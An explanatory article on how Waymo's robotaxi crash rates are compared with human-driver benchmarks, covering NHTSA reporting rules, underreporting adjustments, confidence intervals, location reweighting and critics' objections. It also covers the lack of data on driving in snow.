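# Comparing robotaxi crash rates with human drivers, and the missing winter data

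## How crash rates are measured for robotaxis and for people

A robotaxi is a taxi driven entirely by software, which passengers order through an app. The best-documented operator in the United States is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271 million driverless miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger.

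Robotaxi operators argue that their cars crash less often than human drivers do. They compare the fleet's crashes per mile with the human benchmark, which is crashes per mile for people driving in the same cities. The crash and mileage counts come from record systems that different people built for different purposes, so they need a good deal of adjustment before the comparison is fair.

### What counts as driverless

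SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard, defines the six levels commonly used to describe driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human driver has to supervise throughout and be ready to take over. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. Because the human and the software share the driving, these cars' crash records are weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

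Robotaxis are Level 4, which means that the software does all the driving inside stated conditions and the car has to bring itself to a safe stop without help if something fails. A Level 3 car also drives itself but can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, do not exist yet, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies also test Level 4 cars with an employee behind the wheel, and those miles are not driverless miles.

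The "stated conditions" are the operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather for which a company designs the system. For example, a service might allow its cars to drive only on surface streets inside a mapped boundary around a city center, at up to 45 mph, in dry weather or rain. Freeways, streets one block past the boundary, and the city center during a snowstorm would all be outside that domain.

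Weather complicates the definition of a car's operating domain because snow can start during a trip, whereas map boundaries are fixed. Under SAE International's standard, a passing change such as bad weather or hidden lane lines does not automatically put the car outside its domain. The driving system determines when conditions have become bad enough that it must stop.

Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives a stuck car information or advice while the software still does the driving. For instance, the person might tell the car that the object ahead is an empty bag it can drive over. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes in real time.

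### Crash reports from the companies

Robotaxi crash counts come from the companies. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA wanted early warning of defects rather than a measure of crash rates, so the data is hard to use for calculating them.

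The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi counts as involved even if it touched nothing, provided someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The company has to report if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over, and this includes allegations it has not verified. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to report on time or in full.

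Until June 2025, a crash was reportable if it caused any property damage, even a scrape to the car's underside as it turned into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 raised the threshold for minor crashes. A company now has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to the hospital, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the robotaxi crashed alone or was the one that struck something. These thresholds look likely to last, since NHTSA asks for a three-year extension of the reporting on the new terms in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

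Under the new rule, a company must report a crash in which its robotaxi taps a delivery van and scratches it, but not one in which the van taps the robotaxi and leaves the same scratch. No human crash record makes this distinction, so Waymo (2025) announced in the release notes to its safety data that it would stop comparing its minor property-damage crashes with human ones. Waymo expects its counts of injury and airbag crashes to be unaffected. This follows directly from the rule's text for airbag crashes, but there seems to be a small gap for injury crashes. Suppose another car bumps a robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and giving a passenger a sore neck, but the passenger never goes to the hospital. Neither reporting rule clearly covers that crash, although a careful company might well report it anyway.

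The bigger omission is mileage. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars go. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page on the data, warns that the crash counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure, meaning the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened. A company with more reports may have driven more. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but according to IIHS the other companies do not, so most of the usable evidence is about Waymo.

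### Crash reports from the police

Human drivers don't have to report every minor crash. Their crash counts come from police reports, which the states compile, and their mileage comes from state and federal estimates of the total distance that vehicles travel. The mileage estimates that Waymo uses are annual averages for a whole place, so they don't show how many of those miles people drove at night or in snow.

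Police records also leave out many crashes. States set their own damage thresholds for a report, such as $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Vermont. In Pennsylvania, a vehicle has to need a tow. Many drivers whose crashes meet the threshold never call the police, some because they fear a higher insurance premium.

*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), the standard federal source, estimates that 31.9% of injury crashes and 59.7% of crashes with property damage only go unreported. Analysts can use these shares to correct police counts upward, which is called an underreporting adjustment. If police files hold only 68.1% of injury crashes, 100 recorded injury crashes represent 100 ÷ 0.681, or about 147, actual ones. By the same calculation, 100 recorded property-damage crashes represent about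 248.

Those are large corrections, and the figures behind them are less precise than their decimal places suggest. They come partly from interviews with roughly 2,300 households in 2009 and 2010. The survey gathered little about injuries to other people in the respondent's car, so Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the earlier unreported injury rates by 1.51 to cover them. The result is also a national figure, and Waymo concedes there is evidence that reporting habits differ from place to place.

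The missing crashes are mostly mild, though. By the same federal estimates, about 34% of people with minor injuries never appear in a police report, compared with 6% of people with serious injuries and almost nobody with critical injuries. Errors in the adjustment therefore matter less when comparing more severe crashes.

Researchers can also exclude robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. IIHS did this with company reports from 2021 to 2024, judging for each crash whether a reasonable person would have told the police. It classed 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged as police-reportable. By that judgment, comparing the raw company count with police figures overstates robotaxi crashes more than fourfold.

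Robotaxis and human drivers should be compared by their crashed-vehicle rate, which is the number of vehicles involved in crashes divided by the miles that all vehicles in the group drove. A robotaxi company records only its own cars and miles, so its figure is already of this kind, and the human figure has to match. Counting crashes instead gives a lower rate, because one crash can involve several vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is half a crash per 100 miles driven, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's example from 2022 national data has 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it should.

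### Injuries and rates

Police in almost every state grade injuries on a five-letter scale called KABCO. K means killed, A means a disabling injury, B means an evident but non-disabling injury, C means a possible injury and O means no apparent injury. The most severe category in Waymo's comparisons, "serious injury or worse," covers any crash in which at least one person, including a pedestrian or someone in another car, was graded K or A.

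An officer without medical training picks the letter, sometimes after the ambulance has left. States also define an A differently, and Blincoe and colleagues call the ratings "coarse and inconsistently coded." Serious-injury rates from Arizona and California may not measure quite the same thing, which is one good reason to compare a fleet with drivers in its own cities. Company reports under the Standing General Order use a different scale, from minor to fatal, so Waymo requests the police report for crashes it reported as serious or fatal and uses the officer's letter.

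Crash rates are reported per million miles because crashes are rare on any single mile and because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if its driving improves. Miles per crash gives the same information, but equal increases in it can look like equal improvements when they aren't. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million, also an increase of 250,000, cuts it by only a quarter.

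### What a small count can show

Serious crashes are so rare that chance strongly affects the count. A hypothetical fleet that drives 10 million miles and has 4 serious crashes has a rate of 0.4 per million miles, but the same cars on the same roads might easily have had 2 crashes, or 7. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well.

Waymo uses the exact Poisson method, named after the standard distribution for counts of independent events, to find which long-run averages are consistent with an observed count. Suppose a fleet has 4 crashes in 10 million miles. If its true average were 1.09 crashes per 10 million miles, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 or more, so 1.09 is the low end of the interval. If the true average were 10.24, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 or fewer, so 10.24 is the high end. Dividing by 10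 gives an interval from 0.11 to 1.02 crashes per million miles, more than a ninefold range. If human drivers had a rate of 0.8, the fleet's measured rate of 0.4 would be half theirs, but its true rate could still be higher.

A larger crash count narrows the range. Waymo's example is 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and the same method gives a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.67. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty of this kind because it is based on billions of miles.

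The interval accounts only for chance. It would be just as narrow if the underreporting estimate were badly off or if the fleet had driven in easier conditions than the human drivers it is compared with.

A crash rate reflects the roads, hours and weather in which it was measured. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. That makes the comparison fair for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it leaves open what, if anything, we can infer from the published rates about a driverless car on a snow-covered street.

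## Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the cities it serves

Waymo's series of comparisons starts with the 7.1 million driverless miles its fleet had completed by a point in 2023. Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared those miles with human driving in a 2024 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the paper's results as a crashed-vehicle rate 80% below the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury and 55% below it for police-reported crashes. The 7.1 million miles were too few for firm statistics on rarer, more severe crashes.

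By the end of January 2025, the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, which let the team test more. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that the fleet had lower rates than human drivers of injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag. All three differences were statistically significant. The fleet did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types the team compared.

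Waymo now keeps the comparison on its safety page and updates it as federal crash data comes out. Over 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had, 83% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta in June and gave reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%, in the same order, for 220 million miles. The latest release as of late November runs through June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles, with reductions of 95%, 82% and 82%.

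The injury figure has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown 38-fold. Waymo added cities and changed its software over that time, so the result evidently doesn't depend on one lucky period of driving. But the method has stayed much the same, and a consistent bias in it would also keep the figure steady.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts from the crash reports it files with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can check its selection. It removes crashes into a robotaxi waiting in a legal parking space, because the police treat a parked car as a fixed object. It also removes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police files leave out vehicles that nothing touched. For example, if a robotaxi brakes hard and two cars behind it hit each other, that crash doesn't count. The same rule applies to human drivers,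 but neither rate includes crashes that a car causes without being touched.

Waymo sorts the remaining crashes into overlapping groups by outcome. An injury crash is one in which anyone involved allegedly suffered even a minor injury, or the written account mentions an injury of unknown severity. An airbag crash is one in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. When Waymo can't get the police report on a serious crash in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the serious-injury count may miss one or two recent crashes.

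The human benchmark comes from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data*, a 2024 paper by Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo. They used state crash files and state mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo carries passengers. They included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most.

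These restrictions address part of a complaint from Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, the University of Michigan's transportation research center. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes Liu as saying that Waymo drives mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use highways and fast arterial roads. The benchmark excludes highways but still includes arterials in the neighborhoods where Waymo operates, and Waymo's method has no separate adjustment for speed.

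Only the injury benchmark is adjusted for underreporting. The police-reported human rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The June 2026 benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies a police-reported rate of about 2.56. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% below the adjusted benchmark and 74% below the unadjusted one. The 74% figure understates the gap because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody reported to the police.

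Waymo uses the police-recorded airbag and serious-injury benchmarks without adjusting them for unreported crashes. Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, but Waymo thinks the records for human drivers probably miss more crashes than its own do. If so, these comparisons slightly understate the fleet's advantage.

The human rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In the earlier example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles before someone outside its fleet hits it has one crash per 100 miles. It crashes as often as each human driver but looks twice as dangerous.

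It's easy to mistakenly count human crashes instead of crashed vehicles, because road-safety agencies often publish only the number of crashes. The average crash in the national data involves about 1.8 vehicles. With the June 2026 data, this mistake would put the human injury-crash rate at about 2.1 per million miles and Waymo's rate 68% lower. Also skipping the underreporting adjustment would reduce the difference to about 53%. Together, the two errors would greatly shrink the gap, but Waymo would still have fewer than half as many injury crashes per mile as the human drivers.

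Waymo argues against using injured people per mile as an alternative unit because a large fleet will sometimes have two of its own cars in one crash. The same injuries are then divided by more of the fleet's miles, so the rate falls even though no car drives better. The federal reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, so they can't be used to count injured people.

Waymo's publicity is less careful about this. In a post on the June data, Waymo (2026) claims that at least 841 people avoided an injury, whereas its safety page gives 841 as the estimated reduction in injury *crashes*. The wording is defensible because an injury crash hurts at least one person, but 841 is a central estimate, and "at least" makes it sound like a minimum. Without the underreporting adjustment, the same calculation gives roughly 510.

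Researchers have tried to standardize such choices with the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which sets out good practice for studies of a driverless fleet's past crashes. It asks researchers to match the fleet's data and the human data as closely as the records allow, and to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Kusano and colleagues assessed their 2025 study against the checklist in an online appendix, and it is on the way to becoming an international standard. The advice seems sound, and Waymo's critics could use it as easily as Waymo can. But Waymo staff helped write the checklist, and its lead author, Scanlon, is also the lead author of the human benchmarks, so meeting it is not an independent endorsement of a Waymo study.

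### Results through June 2026

The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate first and the human benchmark second.

| Area | Driverless miles | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 vs 3.77 (−82%) | 0.29 vs 1.61 (−82%) | 0.01 vs 0.21 (−95%) |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 vs 1.95 (−71%) | 0.30 vs 1.32 (−77%) | 0.01 vs 0.10 (−90%) |
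| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 vs 6.71 (−90%) | 0.32 vs 1.93 (−84%) | 0.02 vs 0.39 (−94%) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 vs 2.49 (−65%) | 0.28 vs 1.23 (−77%) | 0.00 vs 0.15 (−100%) |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 vs 3.25 (−84%) | 0.24 vs 2.32 (−90%) | 0.00 vs 0.17 (−100%) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 vs 6.44 (−87%) | 0.23 vs 2.77 (−92%) | 0.00 vs 0.22 (−100%) |

At the benchmark rates, human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, compared with about 182 for Waymo. For serious-injury crashes, the figures are about 58 and 3. Although 3 is a small count, chance can't explain a gap this large. By the exact Poisson method, a count of 3 is consistent with a true average of up to about 8.8, which is less than a sixth of the human figure. If missing police reports had hidden five more serious crashes, Waymo's count would still be about 86% below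 the benchmark.

Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two in the same 8.6 million miles, and would have none roughly 15% of the time. Waymo has also had none in Los Angeles, which is considerably stronger evidence because the human benchmark there implies about ten.

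Human injury rates differ between cities far more than Waymo's do. Waymo's rate runs from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A city's percentage reduction therefore depends mostly on its human rate. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts, so the overall reduction depends heavily on that city's benchmark, including how Waymo adjusts it for location. Across the other four areas, the reduction in injury crashes is about 73%.

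Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that another complication is that around half of Waymo's miles in California are empty. A regular taxi carries only its driver half the time and two people the other half, he reasons, while a robotaxi carries nobody half the time and one person the other half. The robotaxi has a third as many occupants on average, so Koopman would expect about a third as much harm to them even if it crashed just as often.

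Empty robotaxis have no occupants to injure, which is a fair objection to comparing injury counts, but Waymo has a good reply. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are 82% below the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes. The injury count also includes people outside the car. Crashes that injured pedestrians are 93% below the benchmark, and empty seats can't explain that reduction.

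### Which crashes the fleet avoids

Waymo also compares injury crashes by type, for all five areas together.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
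| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Knock-on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. People misjudge gaps, run red lights and fail to look, which gives an advantage to a car that obeys the signals and has sensors on every side. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes, in which a car leaves the road or hits a pole, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers. They had no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 54. Icy roads tend to cause single-vehicle crashes, and Waymo's miles include almost no ice.

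Waymo's reduction in front-to-rear crashes is smaller than its overall reduction, at 48% for injury crashes and 41% for airbag crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those that human drivers would have had. Waymo's totals don't separate the crashes in which a robotaxi hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind.

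Most of Waymo's rear-end crashes seem to be ones in which another car hits the robotaxi from behind. A simple rear-end crash involves one striking car and one struck car, and the human benchmark counts both. A car that never struck anyone but was struck as often as the average driver would therefore show a 50% reduction, and Waymo's is 48%. Airbag data also suggest that Waymo's cars rarely run into others, since front airbags deploy in the striking car. Waymo had 0.29 crashes per million miles with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, but only 0.05 per million miles with one inside the Waymo. The corresponding figures for human drivers are 1.61 and 1.06.

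The robotaxis may still be partly responsible. A car that stops where people don't expect it to will get hit more often, whoever is legally at fault. Waymo correctly points out that its totals already include crashes into its stopped cars, and on that evidence any such effect is too small to raise the rear-end rate above the human one. But there could be a smaller effect within the 48%. If robotaxis were struck more often than average but almost never struck anyone, the total would look much the same.

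*Where ADS Crashes Differ* partly checks Waymo's results without using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in human driving with the mix in driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, for all companies that report to NHTSA. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes overall, its share shrinks. The shares of intersection and single-vehicle crashes differ from those in human driving in the same direction as Waymo's rates. The comparison can't confirm the size of any reduction, however, and it still depends on Waymo's reporting because many of the crash reports are Waymo's own.

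### Which human drivers to compare with

The human benchmark is an average of all drivers on those streets, including people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for its question of how robotaxis change the safety of a city's roads as they are now. Researchers evaluated electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking the same way.

A passenger may instead want to know whether the robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo has taken this question seriously since at least 2020, when it had very few driverless miles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) warned against comparing the software only with drivers at their worst, because the software would pass that test too easily. Waymo wanted a benchmark that reflected what a "nominal safe driver" would do in a given situation.

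Waymo later built a model of a human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict." The modeled driver is sober and already looking at the hazard when it appears. Waymo uses the model to test how well its software avoids collisions. This is a demanding standard, since nobody drives like that all the time.

Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for NIEON, its model of a sober and attentive driver, because a rate needs miles as well as crashes. The crashes can be roughly counted because police reports sometimes record that a driver was drunk. But nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, and a driver's attention can lapse several times on one trip.

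Suppose, as a made-up example, that impaired and distracted driving made up 10% of miles and 40% of injury crashes. The other 90% of miles would then have 60% of the crashes, or about 2.5 per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 73% lower. To match Waymo, attentive and sober drivers would have to crash 82% less often than the average driver. That seems like a lot, since attentive drivers also get hit by inattentive ones, but it's a guess without data on how many miles people drive while impaired or distracted.

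Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Open Plans, a New York group that campaigns on street policy, wrote a report with the Sam Schwartz transportation research program at Hunter College. They argue that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday drivers and that robotaxi companies should have to compare themselves with for-hire drivers. The researchers put Waymo's nationwide rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet, the news site Gothamist reported. They also found that Waymo has fewer injury crashes overall, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Changing Lanes.

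The 1.5 figure is weak because Waymo has so few serious crashes that one more or one fewer would change the rate substantially. The comparison is also between Waymo's driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles and taxis in New York, although crash rates differ a lot between cities. The researchers mention discrepancies in New York's data on serious crashes involving for-hire vehicles.

The idea behind this estimate is better than the number itself. Many robotaxi trips replace trips with professional drivers, so those drivers are part of the status quo that Waymo says it wants to measure. Waymo replies that no public data gives the crashes and miles of taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. New York, at least, has enough data for a first attempt at the comparison.

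### Remote staff and software updates

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, is one of Waymo's best-known critics. She argues that the people who help stuck robotaxis remotely could affect estimates of how safe the driverless system is. Zipper quotes her as saying that a company can't call its car safe without disclosing "the nature of human babysitting." She also thinks remote staff may have played a part when many Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked intersections during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025.

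Waymo replied that TÜV SÜD, a German safety certification company, had audited its remote assistance program and found that it followed the industry's best practices. Waymo also says its remote workers supply information, whereas Zipper describes them as backup drivers who occasionally take the controls.

The audit doesn't really resolve the objection, because a remote assistance program can follow best practice and still prevent an unknown number of crashes. That matters less for claims about the whole service, since Waymo's crash rate includes the effect of remote staff, and it makes no difference to a pedestrian in Phoenix whether the software or a person prevents a crash. But Cummings is right that Waymo's published numbers don't show how well the software would do alone, or how the service would do with fewer helpers per car or in conditions where the cars request help more often.

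In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Cummings also suggested that a software update might have introduced the fault. Waymo didn't address that directly, but Trent Victor, its director of safety research, said that every major update goes through "rigorous testing and readiness review." Errors like this don't show up in a crash rate unless a car hits someone.

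The data page pools all driverless miles to date, so it doesn't give separate results for each software version. Liu doubts that it makes sense to pool versions 1.0 to 3.0 and compare them with human drivers, and Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo argues that splitting the miles makes each comparison statistically weaker, that recent miles already make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' braking systems.

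About four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles came after January 2025, but pooling all the miles can still hide a short rise in the injury rate. If the rate had tripled during the latest three months, when the fleet drove about 50 million miles, the cumulative rate would still have been about 75% below the benchmark.

Waymo's published injury rate was 82% below the human benchmark after 220 million miles and again after 271 million. If the benchmark and the mix of cities changed little between the two releases, the rate over the newest 50 million miles must also have been roughly 80% to 85% below the human rate.

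Waymo's statistical argument is also getting weaker as the fleet grows. Human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes in 50 million miles, which is enough for a separate test every quarter. Waymo acknowledges that more mileage will let it analyze shorter periods. Serious-injury crashes are harder to test quarterly because only about ten would be expected at the human rate, and software releases don't line up with quarters. Still, quarterly injury rates would provide much of the odometer reset that Koopman wants.

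### Deaths and total harm

Waymo publishes no separate fatality rate. It counts deaths together with serious injuries because, if it counted serious injuries alone, a system that turned some of them into deaths would look safer than it is. That is a good reason to include deaths with serious injuries, but not to leave out a separate count of deaths. Waymo says it intends to add one later, and it is waiting mainly because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful result.

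Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the rates for Zipper. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo's rate looks worse.

This calculation has the two-car problem, because the American figure counts deaths over everybody's miles, while the Waymo figure counts each fatal crash involving one of its cars. If two cars collide and one driver dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. The matching human rate would be vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, which is higher than deaths per mile because many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. And at one death per 80 million miles, 127 million miles would bring 1.6 deaths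 on average, so a count of two is almost no evidence either way. Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a clear conclusion.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, argues that this kind of doubt ignores how large the other differences are. On a wide range of measures, Waymo's cars put people in danger 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. The Argument has the better case on injuries and airbag crashes on city streets, because none of the critics' proposed corrections comes close to closing the gap. Zipper is right that nobody knows yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers when it comes to deaths.

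Zipper's other worry is that convenient robotaxis will make people travel more, so that total deaths could rise even if each mile is safer. Waymo answers that its robotaxis would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cancel out their benefit, which it considers unrealistic. The 80% figure doesn't follow from Waymo's data. At the June injury rates, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes went up. But a robotaxi mile that replaces no human driving, such as a trip someone would otherwise have made by train, adds some risk from the start. The net effect depends on how people would otherwise have traveled, which crash rates per mile don't measure.

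Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of fatal crashes would take about 2 billion miles. At the spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that total, or less if the fleet keeps growing. In the meantime, Waymo has used simulations to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

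## Adjusting the human baseline for place, and why weather is harder

People crash much more often on some streets than on others, so a fair human benchmark has to reflect where the robotaxis drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a comparison of crashes per mile also has to match geography, operating conditions and operating domain.

Waymo uses location reweighting to adjust the human benchmark, so that each part of a city counts in proportion to the miles robotaxis drive there. The method comes from *Dynamic Benchmarks* by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), all Waymo employees. The same arithmetic would work for weather, but no one knows how many miles people drive in each kind of weather.

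### How location reweighting works

Chen and colleagues started with 2022 police records for San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. They divided each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers (half a square mile) and counted the passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets in each cell.

They estimated the miles people drove in each cell from a federal database of average daily traffic on each stretch of road. For example, a half-mile stretch that carries 10,000 vehicles a day adds 5,000 miles a day to its cell. They then divided each cell's crashed vehicles by its miles to get its human crash rate.

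The last step is to average the cells' rates, using the robotaxis' miles as weights:

adjusted benchmark = (m₁ × h₁ + m₂ × h₂ + … + mₙ × hₙ) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here h₁ is the human crash rate in cell 1, m₁ is the number of miles the robotaxis drove there, and n is the number of cells. The result estimates how often people would crash if they spread their driving across the city the way the robotaxis do.

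Take an invented city with three cells:

| Cell | Human miles | Human crashed vehicles | Human rate per million miles | Robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 20 million | 160 | 8 | 4 million |
| Inner neighborhoods | 30 million | 120 | 4 | 4 million |
| Outer neighborhoods | 50 million | 100 | 2 | 2 million |

The city's ordinary human rate is 380 crashed vehicles in 100 million miles, or 3.8 per million. The reweighted rate is (4 × 8 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10, or 5.2 per million, which is 37% higher. If the robotaxis had 13 crashes in their 10 million miles, their rate of 1.3 per million would be 66% below the ordinary rate and 75% below the reweighted rate.

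From the robotaxi data, the formula uses only the share of miles driven in each area. If the robotaxis had driven 20% of their miles downtown, 30% in the inner neighborhoods and 50% in the outer ones, as people do, the formula would give 3.8 again.

### What the adjustment does to Waymo's results

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. The table shows how much the formula raised or lowered the human benchmark.

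| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | +38% | +14% | +21% |
| Any injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | +32% | +12% | +24% |
| Serious injury or worse | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

The figures for deaths are very uncertain because there were few fatal crashes. In San Francisco, the 90% confidence interval runs from 12% lower to 34% higher.

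The adjustment changes as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a southwestern neighborhood where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so reweighting lowered the human benchmark at first. Reweighting began to raise the benchmark once the service had spread to the busy northeast. It made almost no difference for Waymo's earlier Arizona fleet, which drove only in the suburb of Chandler.

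By 2024 the location adjustment nearly always raised the human crash rate, which makes Waymo's reduction look larger. If the 2024 adjustments for injury crashes still held in June 2026, removing them would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 90% to 86% in San Francisco, from 71% to 66% in Phoenix and from 65% to 53% in Los Angeles. Across all five areas, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 77%. The adjustment matters a good deal in Los Angeles, but most of the overall reduction remains without it.

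The cells are coarse because police reports don't always place a crash exactly and the federal database lacks traffic counts for many small local streets. Half a square mile can hold both a dangerous main road and quiet side streets, and the formula treats all miles in the cell alike. Chen and colleagues expect coarse cells to make the adjustment too small. That is likely if the robotaxis favor the riskier streets within a cell, as they favor the riskier cells within a city, but the data are too rough to show whether they do.

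### Matching the time of day

The formula works just as well with hours in place of map cells. Chen and colleagues split the day into five time windows, but they could do this only for San Francisco, where the county transportation authority had estimated how many miles people drove in each window in 2016.

Waymo's cars drove 40.5% of their miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for people. In that window, human drivers had airbag crashes at 1.52 times their average rate. The cars drove a smaller share of their miles than people did during the morning commute, when human crash rates were lowest. Adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's driving hours raised it by 7% for police-reported crashes, 5% for injury crashes, 16% for airbag crashes and 12% for serious injuries. The adjustment lowered the benchmark for deaths by 2%, though with a wide margin of error.

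Those effects are smaller than the effects of place, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate the two separately. Multiplying them together could be wrong, because the cars that operate late may also be the ones that operate downtown.

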